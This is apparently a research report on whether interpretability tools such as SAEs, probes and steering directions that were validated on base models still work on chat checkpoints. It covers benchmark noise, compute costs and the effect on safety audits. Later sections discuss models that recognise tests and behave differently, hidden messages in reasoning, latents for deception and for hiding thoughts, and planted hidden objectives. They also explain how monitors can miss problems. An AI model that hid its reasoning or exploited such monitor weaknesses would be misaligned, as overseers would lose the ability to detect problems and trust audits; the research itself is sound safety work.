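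The acceptable range for both numbers depends on what the tool is for. A company that wants to detect harmful requests could set the margin as the number of additional harmful requests it is willing to miss at a fixed false-alarm rate. Explained variance doesn't translate into missed requests, so a margin on it wouldn't show whether the tool misses too many.

A tool should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap between the two tools lies inside the margin, which makes a small test harder to pass. Finding no statistically significant difference is a weak reason to pass a tool, because a small enough test will rarely detect a difference even when one exists.

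### How much noise a difference must exceed

Scores on interpretability benchmarks vary even when nothing about the tool or the model has changed. Chanin measured this for six of SAEBench's evaluations by running each one five times, with different seeds, on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over those runs, two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each must differ by at least

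$$\lvert\Delta\rvert^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is higher than the usual 2.77 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. If the researcher scores each SAE $S$ times and compares the averages, the threshold falls to

$$\lvert\Delta\rvert^{*}_{S} = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

Chanin gives this as $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. For sparse probing with a single latent, $s$ is 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035 for single runs, about 0.020 for three and about 0.013 for five. If a base SAE scored 0.74 on the chat model and a native SAE scored 0.76, one run of each wouldn't be enough to show a difference.

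Chanin also tested whether the metrics measure the right thing, which a steady score does not guarantee. He generated artificial activations from a dictionary of 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them. Because he knew the true directions, he could calculate how closely each SAE had recovered them and check whether the benchmark scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference, single runs | Rank correlation with true quality |
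|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 |

Chanin recommends against using two of the metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). With 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the average score, and the scores are unrelated to true quality. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones at 10 latents, where the metric otherwise looks acceptable. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

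His third check tested whether the metrics could distinguish SAEs on a real model. He trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. He then trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error.

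The gap between a transferred SAE and a native one may well be as small as the gap between those variants, so most SAEBench scores probably wouldn't show it. The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench that does sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five. Like ordinary sparse probing, it doesn't test the SAE's directions, so a researcher would need to add a test that edits the model. RAVEL would be suitable, but SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma-2-2B.

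The audit also weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they led.

Chanin's thresholds all come from base models. He left out SAEBench's unlearning metric because it needs a chat model. Even among base models, the noise in a given score varied by up to about a factor of two between SAEs. A researcher should therefore measure $s$ again on the chat checkpoint before deciding that a difference is real.

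### Seeds also change which latents an SAE learns

Rerunning an evaluation captures only part of the noise, because SAE training is also random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and text, in the same order, changing only the seed that set the initial weights. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize their similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

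Only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they weren't simply failures of training. These figures are for TopK SAEs, which were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs.

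Two SAEs trained on the same model can share only 30% of their latents, so finding the same overlap between an SAE trained on a base model and one trained on its chat version doesn't show that post-training replaced most of the model's concepts. To learn about the effect of post-training, a researcher has to train at least two SAEs on each checkpoint and see whether SAEs from different checkpoints overlap less than SAEs from the same checkpoint.

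Conversely, SAEs for a base and a chat model might look more alike than they should if they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why another group found good matches between Gemma Scope SAEs from neighbouring layers.

The number of training runs a test needs depends on the claim. In Chanin's experiment with the Matryoshka variants, the training seed accounted for almost none of the variation in explained variance, but for 71% of the variation in sparse probing with one latent. One SAE per checkpoint may therefore be enough to test reconstruction, but testing a claim about particular latents, such as a latent that fires on harmful requests, requires several SAEs trained with different seeds.

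### Are two checkpoints enough?

A test on the base and deployed checkpoints skips the stages of post-training in between. This rarely matters for deciding whether a tool works on the deployed model, but it matters more for finding out why a tool failed or for monitoring a model during training.

Sometimes the later training stages change very little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes for whether a prompt looks like a test, using Olmo models at 7B and 32B. The probe directions from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and final Think checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was clearly different, with a similarity of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same pattern in a probe for information that OLMo-2-7B had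 to recall from its prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed flat. Testing the base model and any one later checkpoint would have shown nearly the whole change.

Steering for honesty behaved differently. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested a steering method on two sets of Olmo 3 7B checkpoints that come from the same base model, one leading to the Instruct model and the other to the Think model, which reasons before it answers. On the Instruct side, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. On the Think side, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4 at the same stages. Stopping the test at DPO would have underestimated how well the method works on the final Think model. If a developer deploys both models, a test on one is weak evidence about the other.

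*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) gives an unusually full report of results at each training stage. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model designed to be interpretable. Just before the output, the model represents its internal state as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts it learned by itself, and a remainder, so a user can see how much each named concept contributed to a word. The developers measured four properties after pretraining, after mid-training (a shorter run on text with more maths and code) and after post-training, which consisted only of supervised fine-tuning.

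| Property | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the prediction that comes from concepts (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

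Three of the four properties held steady or improved at each stage, but the overlap between named and unnamed concepts fell and then rose sharply. When the two kinds of concept carry the same information, the model may overstate or understate how much a named concept contributed to a word. The report's text describes the final change in overlap as a decrease, but its figures show an increase, which is consistent with its conclusion that the concepts overlap more.

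The size of the effect depends on the starting point. By the end of post-training, overlap had risen by 50% from its level at the end of pretraining, but by 85% from its level at the end of mid-training. The second comparison is the right one for the two-checkpoint requirement because post-training started from the mid-trained model.

Steerling also shows why the final checkpoint needs its own test. Madsen and colleagues scored steering on how strongly the target concept appeared and how fluent the text was, and mid-training raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.148. Mid-training included short phases that taught the model to respond to steering. Post-training left those phases out, and the report gives no steering scores for the post-trained model, so readers can't tell whether the improvement lasted.

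An early pretraining checkpoint is a poor substitute for the base model, because a probe that does badly on the checkpoint may do well on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on Olmo 3 7B at several points in pretraining, using a million labels each time. The error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model.

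Researchers who want to test more stages can choose from several open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* names Marin and Apertus as other families whose developers publish data from different points in training. *Coopshift* lists base, SFT and later checkpoints for smaller families such as SmolLM2.

A sensible default is to test the base and deployed checkpoints first and add others only if the tool fails on the deployed one. The SFT checkpoint is the best one to add next, since the evaluation and recall probes both changed most at that stage.

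### When the base model doesn't show the behaviour

Some behaviours barely exist before post-training. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) added hints towards an answer to questions for four checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B and recorded how often the model followed them. Supervised fine-tuning essentially created this behaviour. DPO then made the model follow hints less often but conceal their influence more. So a tool for detecting when a model follows a hint has almost nothing to detect in the base model.

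Researchers should measure the behaviour on both the base and chat checkpoints before testing any tool. They shouldn't assume that the base model lacks it, since even refusal appears in some base models. A few examples in the prompt may also bring out a behaviour that the base model rarely shows by default.

If there are still too few cases, the base model's result should be "not applicable" rather than a pass or a fail. Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar rule to a chat model. They left Mistral 7B Instruct out of their refusal averages because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, and its own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones.

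The base model is still useful as a control. The researcher can run it on transcripts in which the chat model did or didn't follow a hint, and apply the probe to the base model's activations. If the probe separates the two groups about as well as it does on the chat model, it is probably detecting something in the text, such as the wording of the hint, rather than the chat model's decision to follow it. The probe might still help sort transcripts, but it would be weak evidence about what happens inside the chat model.

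The researcher can use the SFT checkpoint for a second test on a model that does show the behaviour. This wouldn't meet the two-checkpoint requirement, and the researcher should say so in the report. But it would show whether the tool works on a version of the model other than the deployed checkpoint.

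## What would the extra testing cost?

Testing existing SAEs on a second checkpoint takes little computing time, less than a day on one consumer graphics card for a small open model. Training new SAEs for that checkpoint takes more, though researchers may be able to adapt old ones with very little. The hardest requirement to meet is access to unreleased base models, which outside researchers can't get by using more computing time.

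SAEs and similar learned dictionaries account for nearly all the extra computation. Armstrong and colleagues' sentiment probe needs only the activations from 100 film reviews and a subtraction, so building a native probe for each checkpoint adds almost no computation. Google likewise describes good SAE suites as costly compared with probes and steering vectors.

### Running the tests

The SAEBench package page on PyPI gives running times for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

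| Evaluation | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Reconstruction and loss recovered | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (sae-probes) | 5 | 25 |
| Sparse probing, original version | 3 | 15 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Published total | 115 | 177 |

(The setup times add up to 178, presumably because of rounding.)

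Setup is work that all SAEs on the same model can share, such as recording activations and training probes. A chat model has different activations from its base, so the researcher has to repeat the setup for it. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend testing each method at several sparsities, because many scores depend heavily on sparsity. For six sparsities on a second checkpoint, the time is

$$6 \times 115 + 177 = 867 \text{ minutes},$$

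or about 14.5 hours.

The full protocol takes longer because it runs both the base and chat SAEs on each model. With six base SAEs and six chat SAEs, testing one model takes 12 × 115 + 177 = 1,557 minutes, or about 26 hours. Testing both models takes about 52 hours, compared with about 14.5 hours for the usual test of base SAEs on the base model.

The first version of the SAEBench paper gives lower totals of 65 minutes per SAE and 107 minutes of setup. Its timing table leaves out RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which together account for the whole difference.

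A researcher could save time by running fewer metrics. Dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, saves only eight minutes per SAE. Running just the reconstruction scores, sae-probes and RAVEL takes 59 minutes per SAE plus 70 minutes of setup, so the twelve SAEs take about 13 hours per checkpoint instead of 26. Someone would first have to prepare RAVEL's data for the chat model. The researcher could spend the saved time on repeat runs, which do more than extra metrics to show whether a small difference is real. Scoring the twelve SAEs five times on these three metrics takes about 60 hours per checkpoint, or more if the setup has to be repeated.

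The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. A 27B model stored at 16 bits per parameter needs 54 GB for its weights alone, so it wouldn't fit on the card used for these timings. The increase with model size varies between evaluations, because sparse probing, SCR and TPP reuse stored activations instead of running the language model again for each SAE. These activations can take up to 100 GB of disk space, even for Gemma-2-2B.

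### Building SAEs for the second checkpoint

A fair test on the chat model needs a native SAE for comparison, and often nobody has trained one. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that training an SAE for the first Gemma 2B on 150 million tokens took about three hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips. The table uses that speed to give rough time estimates for the main options.

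| Way to get a chat-model SAE | Training tokens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, as in the 2024 Mistral-7B swap | 800 million | 16 hours |
| From scratch, as in SAEBench | 500 million | 10 hours |
| From a smaller model's SAE, with 30% to 50% less training | 250 to 350 million | 5 to 7 hours |
| From scratch, stopping early | 50 million | 1 hour |
| By adapting the base SAE | 5 million | 6 minutes |

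These times are useful only for comparing the options, because a larger model or dictionary would take longer. Mistral-7B, for example, has several times as many parameters as the first Gemma 2B.

Training from scratch is the safest choice because the new SAE doesn't depend on the one being tested. Training at six sparsities, for ten hours each, would take 60 hours on four chips, much more than the 14.5 hours of testing on a gaming card. Stopping early might reduce this. When Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs at several points in training, most of the improvement on many metrics had happened by 50 million tokens. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) were each trained on just under that number. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that small numerical gains after that point may matter a lot in practice, especially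 for large dictionaries. An undertrained native SAE would also be easier for the base SAE to match.

Testing claims about particular latents requires even more training, because it needs SAEs trained with several seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found even less overlap between seeds than Paulo and Belrose did: under 5% for two SAEs trained on the output of a single component of Gemma 3 4B. Using three seeds at each of six sparsities would increase the training time from 60 hours to 180.

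### Adapting a base SAE

The option that uses the least compute comes from the 2024 swap experiments, in which researchers continued training their Mistral-7B base SAE on the chat model's activations. This took 5 million tokens, less than 1% of the 800 million used to train a chat SAE from scratch. The adapted SAE reconstructed activations about as well as that chat SAE and used fewer latents per token. It also handled the extreme activations that the unadapted base SAE could not.

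The researchers didn't check whether the adapted latents were as interpretable as those of a chat SAE trained from scratch. Both the 5 million tokens used for adaptation and the text used in the comparison came from the Pile, not from conversations. The later Qwen experiment suggests that adapting on the Pile could fix the reconstruction scores without giving the SAE a usable latent for refusal.

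Google used a better version of this approach for Gemma Scope 2. It started from the base SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Google's technical paper states that this keeps the latents as interpretable as before and cites the 2024 experiments, but the researchers who ran those experiments said they hadn't tested that. The paper's plot of interpretability against how often latents fire covers the base version of Gemma 3 1B, so it doesn't show whether this holds for chat models.

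An adapted SAE is also a questionable reference for judging the base SAE it came from. If the base SAE lacks a concept, a short run of further training may not add it, and the transfer will then look successful because both SAEs lack the concept. Training at least one SAE from scratch on the chat model would help to detect this. Someone who just wants a working SAE for the chat model has less reason to worry about this if they test it on the concept they care about.

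### Starting from a smaller model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, reduced the cost of training an SAE for a large model by starting from a small model's SAE. They fitted one linear map from the large model's activations down to the small model's, and another back up. To use the small SAE on the large model, they map an activation down, pass it through the SAE and map the result back up. These steps combine into a single new SAE. With activations written as rows, its weights are

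$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e \qquad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow \qquad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

Here $W_e$, $b_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ are the small SAE's encoder and decoder weights and biases. $P_\downarrow$ and $b_\downarrow$ define the downward map, and $P_\uparrow$ and $b_\uparrow$ the upward one.

The new SAE isn't good enough to use without more training. It can detect and write only as many independent directions as the small model has, so it misses some of what the large model represents. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share of unexplained variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. The new SAE works better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from Pythia-70M's reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch. The "50% cheaper" in the paper's abstract is the top of that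 range.

The saving depends on already having the small SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that training an SAE from scratch takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations for Pythia-160M and 8.2 × 10¹⁶ for Pythia-70M, while fitting the maps takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If the small SAE also had to be trained, the total would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations even with the full 50% saving on the large one, which is more than training the large SAE directly. These estimates leave out the computation needed to run the language models to produce the activations.

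Chen and colleagues measured the saving only by how well the SAEs reconstruct activations. They excluded special tokens from the maps' training data, left chat templates to future work, and moved SAEs between model sizes rather than from base to chat. For a base model and its chat version, adapting the base SAE directly looks like it would take far less compute. Stitching would be more useful to someone who already has an SAE for a small chat model and wants one for a larger chat model in the same family.

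### What a full suite costs

The computation and storage needed grow quickly for anyone who wants SAEs at every layer of several models. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), the first collection used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 gives storage and parameter figures instead of computation. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

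Tools that span several layers are the most expensive to rebuild. Without special measures, the computation for a tool that connects every pair of layers grows with the square of the number of layers. Google's team reduced this computation by writing more efficient code and starting from single-layer SAEs. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders, which model computation across all layers at once, for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Few academic groups could pay for a second suite on this scale, so testing both checkpoints of large models will depend on what the developers publish.

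### Labels, researchers' time and access

Metrics for particular concepts need labelled examples. SAEBench's original sparse probing has 35 tasks, each with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and takes its labels from existing datasets such as product reviews and news articles. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics can cover only the small share of concepts that have reliable labels. Testing a chat model on ordinary topics requires little extra labelling, since the researcher can put the same reviews into a chat template.

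Labels for the model's own behaviour cost more, because each new chat model writes different replies and someone has to label those replies, for example as deceptive. A label that marks a prompt as harmful is valid for any model. Public collections of conversations can supply the prompts, but not the labels for new replies. Simple behaviours may need few labels, since Armstrong and colleagues built a good refusal direction from 32 labelled prompts. Deception would probably need many more, because a person often can't tell from a reply alone whether the model was being deceptive.

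The published running times don't include researchers' time. For a small model, preparing the test could easily take longer than running it. According to PyPI, running SAEBench on a new model means setting the batch size and number format, plus the layer name for RAVEL. Researchers should keep the batch size the same for all the SAEs in a comparison, because changing it can slightly change some results. Adding chat templates and special tokens would take more work. Smaller tasks include requesting access to the biology data for the unlearning metric and setting up a paid OpenAI account for automated interpretability.

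When a developer releases only the chat model, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B, outside researchers can't test the base model, whatever their budget. They could test a similar pair of open models instead, but that is weaker evidence because post-training differs between developers. The developer already has the base checkpoint, and its computing costs would be the same as anyone else's. But publishing the checkpoint could help competitors and give people a model with fewer safeguards. The developer could avoid both problems by running the outsiders' tests internally, but the outsiders would then have to trust its results.

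### Who would pay?

Researchers who develop a new method would have to test it on the second checkpoint as well. If the method is a way of training SAEs, six SAEs on a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would take about 60 hours to train and 14.5 hours to test. The researchers would also need SAEs of the established types on the same checkpoint for comparison, and training those could take several times as much compute as training the new ones.

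A benchmark's maintainer could train the comparison SAEs once, so that each author doesn't have to. SAEBench has 126 such SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Training the same set on the chat model would take about 52 days on four TPU chips at the speed assumed above, or less if the maintainer trained several SAEs on the same activations. Testing the set would take about ten days on one gaming card. That is a lot of compute for an academic group, but after ten or so new methods it would be less than if every author trained even two of the established types at six sparsities.

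Any serious audit has to test the tool on the deployed model, which already requires labelled replies and the native tool for that model. The requirement adds testing on the base model. If the developer provides the base checkpoint and the tool is a probe, that might take an afternoon. If the tool is an SAE suite for a large closed model, only the developer is likely to have both the checkpoint and the money, so the auditor would have to negotiate for the test before the audit starts.

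## How could single-stage validation mislead a safety audit?

Suppose an auditor measures a detector's accuracy on the base model and then uses the detector on the chat model. If it is less accurate there, the auditor will put too much trust in the absence of an alarm. With the figures assumed below, the chance of a hidden problem would be almost five times what the auditor believes. The argument for this risk is based on the transfer experiments and on how developers use interpretability, not on an audit known to have missed a problem for this reason.

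### How interpretability enters an audit

Developers often publish a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Most of the safety tests examine only what the model writes. Interpretability can help when this text may be misleading, for example when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first investigation of this kind on a frontier model before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint, then looked for the latents whose average activation rose most between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. On scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the top ten included several latents for fake or fictional content, which suggested that the model increasingly represented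 the scenarios as staged.

The researchers then tested whether this affected its behaviour. Across 100 of these scenarios, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and it said it seemed to be in a test more than 80% of the time. When they suppressed directions linked to test awareness, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

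The same experiment on an earlier checkpoint increased misbehaviour considerably more than it did in the released model. An auditor who tested only the earlier checkpoint would have identified a real influence on the released model but overestimated its size. Similarly, in the circuit studies, the same components were at work in base and chat models, but at different strengths.

Anthropic also checked that the SAE transferred between checkpoints by confirming that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. That check is useful but limited, because in the Qwen and Gemma experiments, SAEs with decent average scores had lost most of the refusal concept or represented it with different latents. The steering experiment is stronger evidence for the few latents it used, because it tested their effect on the final model.

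The limits of the transfer check matter most for the SAE's negative results. None of the latents that changed during training concerned deception or secrecy, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight" and says they can't rule out deception. If later training had created a concept of deception or secrecy, or moved it to latents with other labels, the comparison could have missed it.

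Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.5 using an SAE with about 3 million latents, trained on an early post-training checkpoint. The SAE helped explain an odd incident during training, in which an automated tester gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team during a scandal. The model ignored them and told the user about recent progress in the field. A latent for prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model through its inputs) fired on the search results, and latents for ignoring such text and for holding back one's true thoughts fired around the reply. Anthropic then monitored these latents on a sample of training transcripts and found the same pattern in some of them.

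The SAE and the transcript both predate the final model, so the gap between them may have been small. The researchers could also check the latents against the transcript, which showed that the model had left out the search results.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built steering directions from pairs of prompts, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and another saying that it is in a conversation. Anthropic recorded the model's own activations, so these directions didn't have to transfer from a base model. It also compared SAE latents across several post-training checkpoints and saw no particularly concerning patterns.

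*White-Box Interpretability*, a page in a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the layers of a post-training checkpoint. Another page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that monitored post-training transcripts using SAE latents for concepts such as deception and test awareness.

| Model | Source of the tool | Use across post-training | Check reported |
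|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAE from a post-training checkpoint | Early checkpoint compared with the final model | Stable reconstruction error and sparsity; random latents as a steering control |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SAE from an early post-training checkpoint | Latents monitored on training transcripts | Random latents as a steering control |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering directions from the model's own activations | SAE latents compared across several checkpoints | Unrelated sentence pairs as a steering control |
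| Claude Mythos Preview | SAE from a post-training checkpoint | Latents monitored on training transcripts | Gradients used to find latents that affect the output |

None of these tools came from a base model, so the simple version of the mistake is a greater risk for people who apply a public base-model SAE to a chat product. The gap between post-training checkpoints is probably smaller, since the test-awareness probes for Olmo were almost identical from the SFT checkpoint onwards. But honesty steering on Olmo 3 changed a great deal after SFT, so an early post-training checkpoint isn't always a safe substitute for the final one.

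Even a developer may test an earlier checkpoint to save money. For both Opus models, Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning contained hidden messages, which required expensive retraining. It ran the test on a pre-final checkpoint and argued that the released model would give similar results. For Opus 4.6, it added that most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and that hidden messages would probably emerge gradually. This argument is reasonable, but testing the final model would provide better evidence.

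The summaries of later system cards also include interpretability findings. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Researchers can follow up positive findings like these by steering the model or reading its transcripts, but they have much less to follow up when a tool finds nothing.

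### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a team builds a detector for some hidden problem on a base model, where it catches 90% of cases. Post-training then changes how the chat model represents the problem, and the detector catches only 50% of cases there, but nobody measures the drop. When the detector flags nothing in the chat model, the team reports that it found no sign of the problem. Readers trust that result as if the detector still caught 90% of cases, which gives them false assurance about the chat model's safety.

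The cost of the mistake follows from Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the chance of a problem before the audit, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the chance of a problem after a clean result is

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

The inputs here are assumed, not measured: a 10% prior chance of a problem and 5% false alarms.

| Assumed detection rate on the chat model | Chance of a problem after no alarm | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
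|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the problem. The 90% detector would miss 10 of them, and the 50% detector would miss 50. In the last row, the detector raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is a problem, so a clean result gives the auditor no information about whether the model has it.

The prior affects the absolute error more than the relative error. With a 1% prior, the two detectors leave chances of about 0.1% and 0.5% that the problem is present. The true chance is still about five times the believed one, but only 0.4 percentage points higher. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on how much harm the problem could do.

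Adding more tools can make the mistake worse. Suppose an auditor runs two detectors and believes that each catches 90% of cases and that their errors are independent. Two clean results would seem to lower the chance of a problem from 10% to 0.12%. If each detector really catches only 50%, the chance is 3.0%, about 24 times higher. It would be higher still if both use the same SAE and miss the same cases. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises a related concern that the evaluators in behavioural tests come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

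A monitor with a fixed cut-off can fail even when its AUC is good on both checkpoints, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Suppose the scores for harmless and problem cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the team sets a cut-off on the base model that gives 90% detection and 5% false alarms. If post-training lowers every score by 1.28 standard deviations, detection at that cut-off falls to 50%, while the AUC stays at 0.98.

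False alarms would also fall, from 5% to about 0.2%, so the failing detector would look more precise. But the team can easily find this fault by running the detector on harmless conversations with the chat model and noticing how rarely it fires. If the scores have only shifted, resetting the cut-off restores 90% detection without any examples of the problem, though it won't be enough if post-training has changed the direction itself.

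A team needs confirmed cases on the chat model to measure detection directly, but perhaps not many. Suppose the team passes any detector that catches at least 15 of 20 independent cases. It will wrongly pass a detector with a 50% detection rate about 2% of the time and wrongly fail one with a 90% rate about 1% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop, say from 90% to 80%, would take many more cases.

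Finding even 20 confirmed cases may be difficult. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that system cards use interpretability on questions where nobody knows the right answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. If developers could easily confirm such cases, they would have less need for the tool. For the same reason, it would be hard to document an audit that failed because of a checkpoint mismatch. Someone would have to discover the missed problem another way and then show that a native tool would have caught it.

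A fall from 90% to 50% is plausible for some behaviours and unlikely for others. Probes for harmful requests barely lost accuracy when moved to later checkpoints, while most refusal directions from base models failed. There isn't enough evidence to choose a realistic figure for deception, which matters more to many audits.

### False alarms

A mismatch can also make a detector raise too many false alarms. If the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% while detection stays at 90%, the chance that an alarm reflects a real problem falls from 67% to 33%. Investigators then spend more time on false alarms and may start to dismiss real ones. A clean result remains almost as reliable, since the chance of a problem after no alarm rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

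The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how hard an alarm can be to interpret. Anthropic tracked a latent that fired on descriptions of scams and false identities, but also when users asked the model to play a human character, including in harmless practice for call-centre work. A monitor using this latent would flag many innocent conversations.

One explanation is that the label "fraud or deception" is too narrow and the latent represents pretence in general. Another, which Anthropic says it can't rule out, is that the model itself connects playing a human with deceiving someone. The latent's meaning might also have changed since the early checkpoint on which Anthropic trained the SAE. There is no evidence that it did, but training an SAE on the final model would help to check. If a fraud latent in the new SAE also fired on harmless roleplay, a change in meaning would be a less likely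 explanation.

The rule for counting alarms also matters. Anthropic looked for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't express by using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It ran the oracle on 50 random tokens from each response to a blackmail scenario and counted the response if the oracle's output for at least one token mentioned being tested.

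Under a rule like that, an oracle that wrongly reported test awareness on 1% of tokens, independently each time, would flag about 39% of responses by mistake, and at 5% it would flag 92%. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. The measured rate fell when Anthropic suppressed a test-awareness direction, so the oracle was probably detecting something real. But the very high rate without steering is hard to interpret unless we know the oracle's false-alarm rate on the same model.

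### Tests with planted behaviours

Because confirmed cases are scarce, researchers can train a problem into a model on purpose. In an auditing game, they fine-tune a model to have a behaviour that it hides, then test whether an auditor does better with a tool than without it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques on models with planted hidden behaviours.

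Karvonen and colleagues report that activation-based tools clearly helped auditors in games of this kind. They think this is partly because of how researchers plant the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour tends to leave unusual content in the activations that isn't in the prompt. For example, one model had learned to keep a word secret. Auditors could find the word by listing the concepts active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and picking out any that weren't in the conversation.

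That strategy relies on a template token, the position where the secret was easiest to read. Many public SAEs are trained without special tokens and might give meaningless results there.

Success in these games is weak evidence that a base-model tool works on a chat model. The auditors rightly examine the fine-tuned model, but a game tests transfer only if they built the tool before the researchers planted the behaviour. Even then, it tests whether the tool still works after narrow fine-tuning, not after the whole of post-training. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 study cited by Karvonen and colleagues, found that interpretability results on planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained those behaviours into the model.

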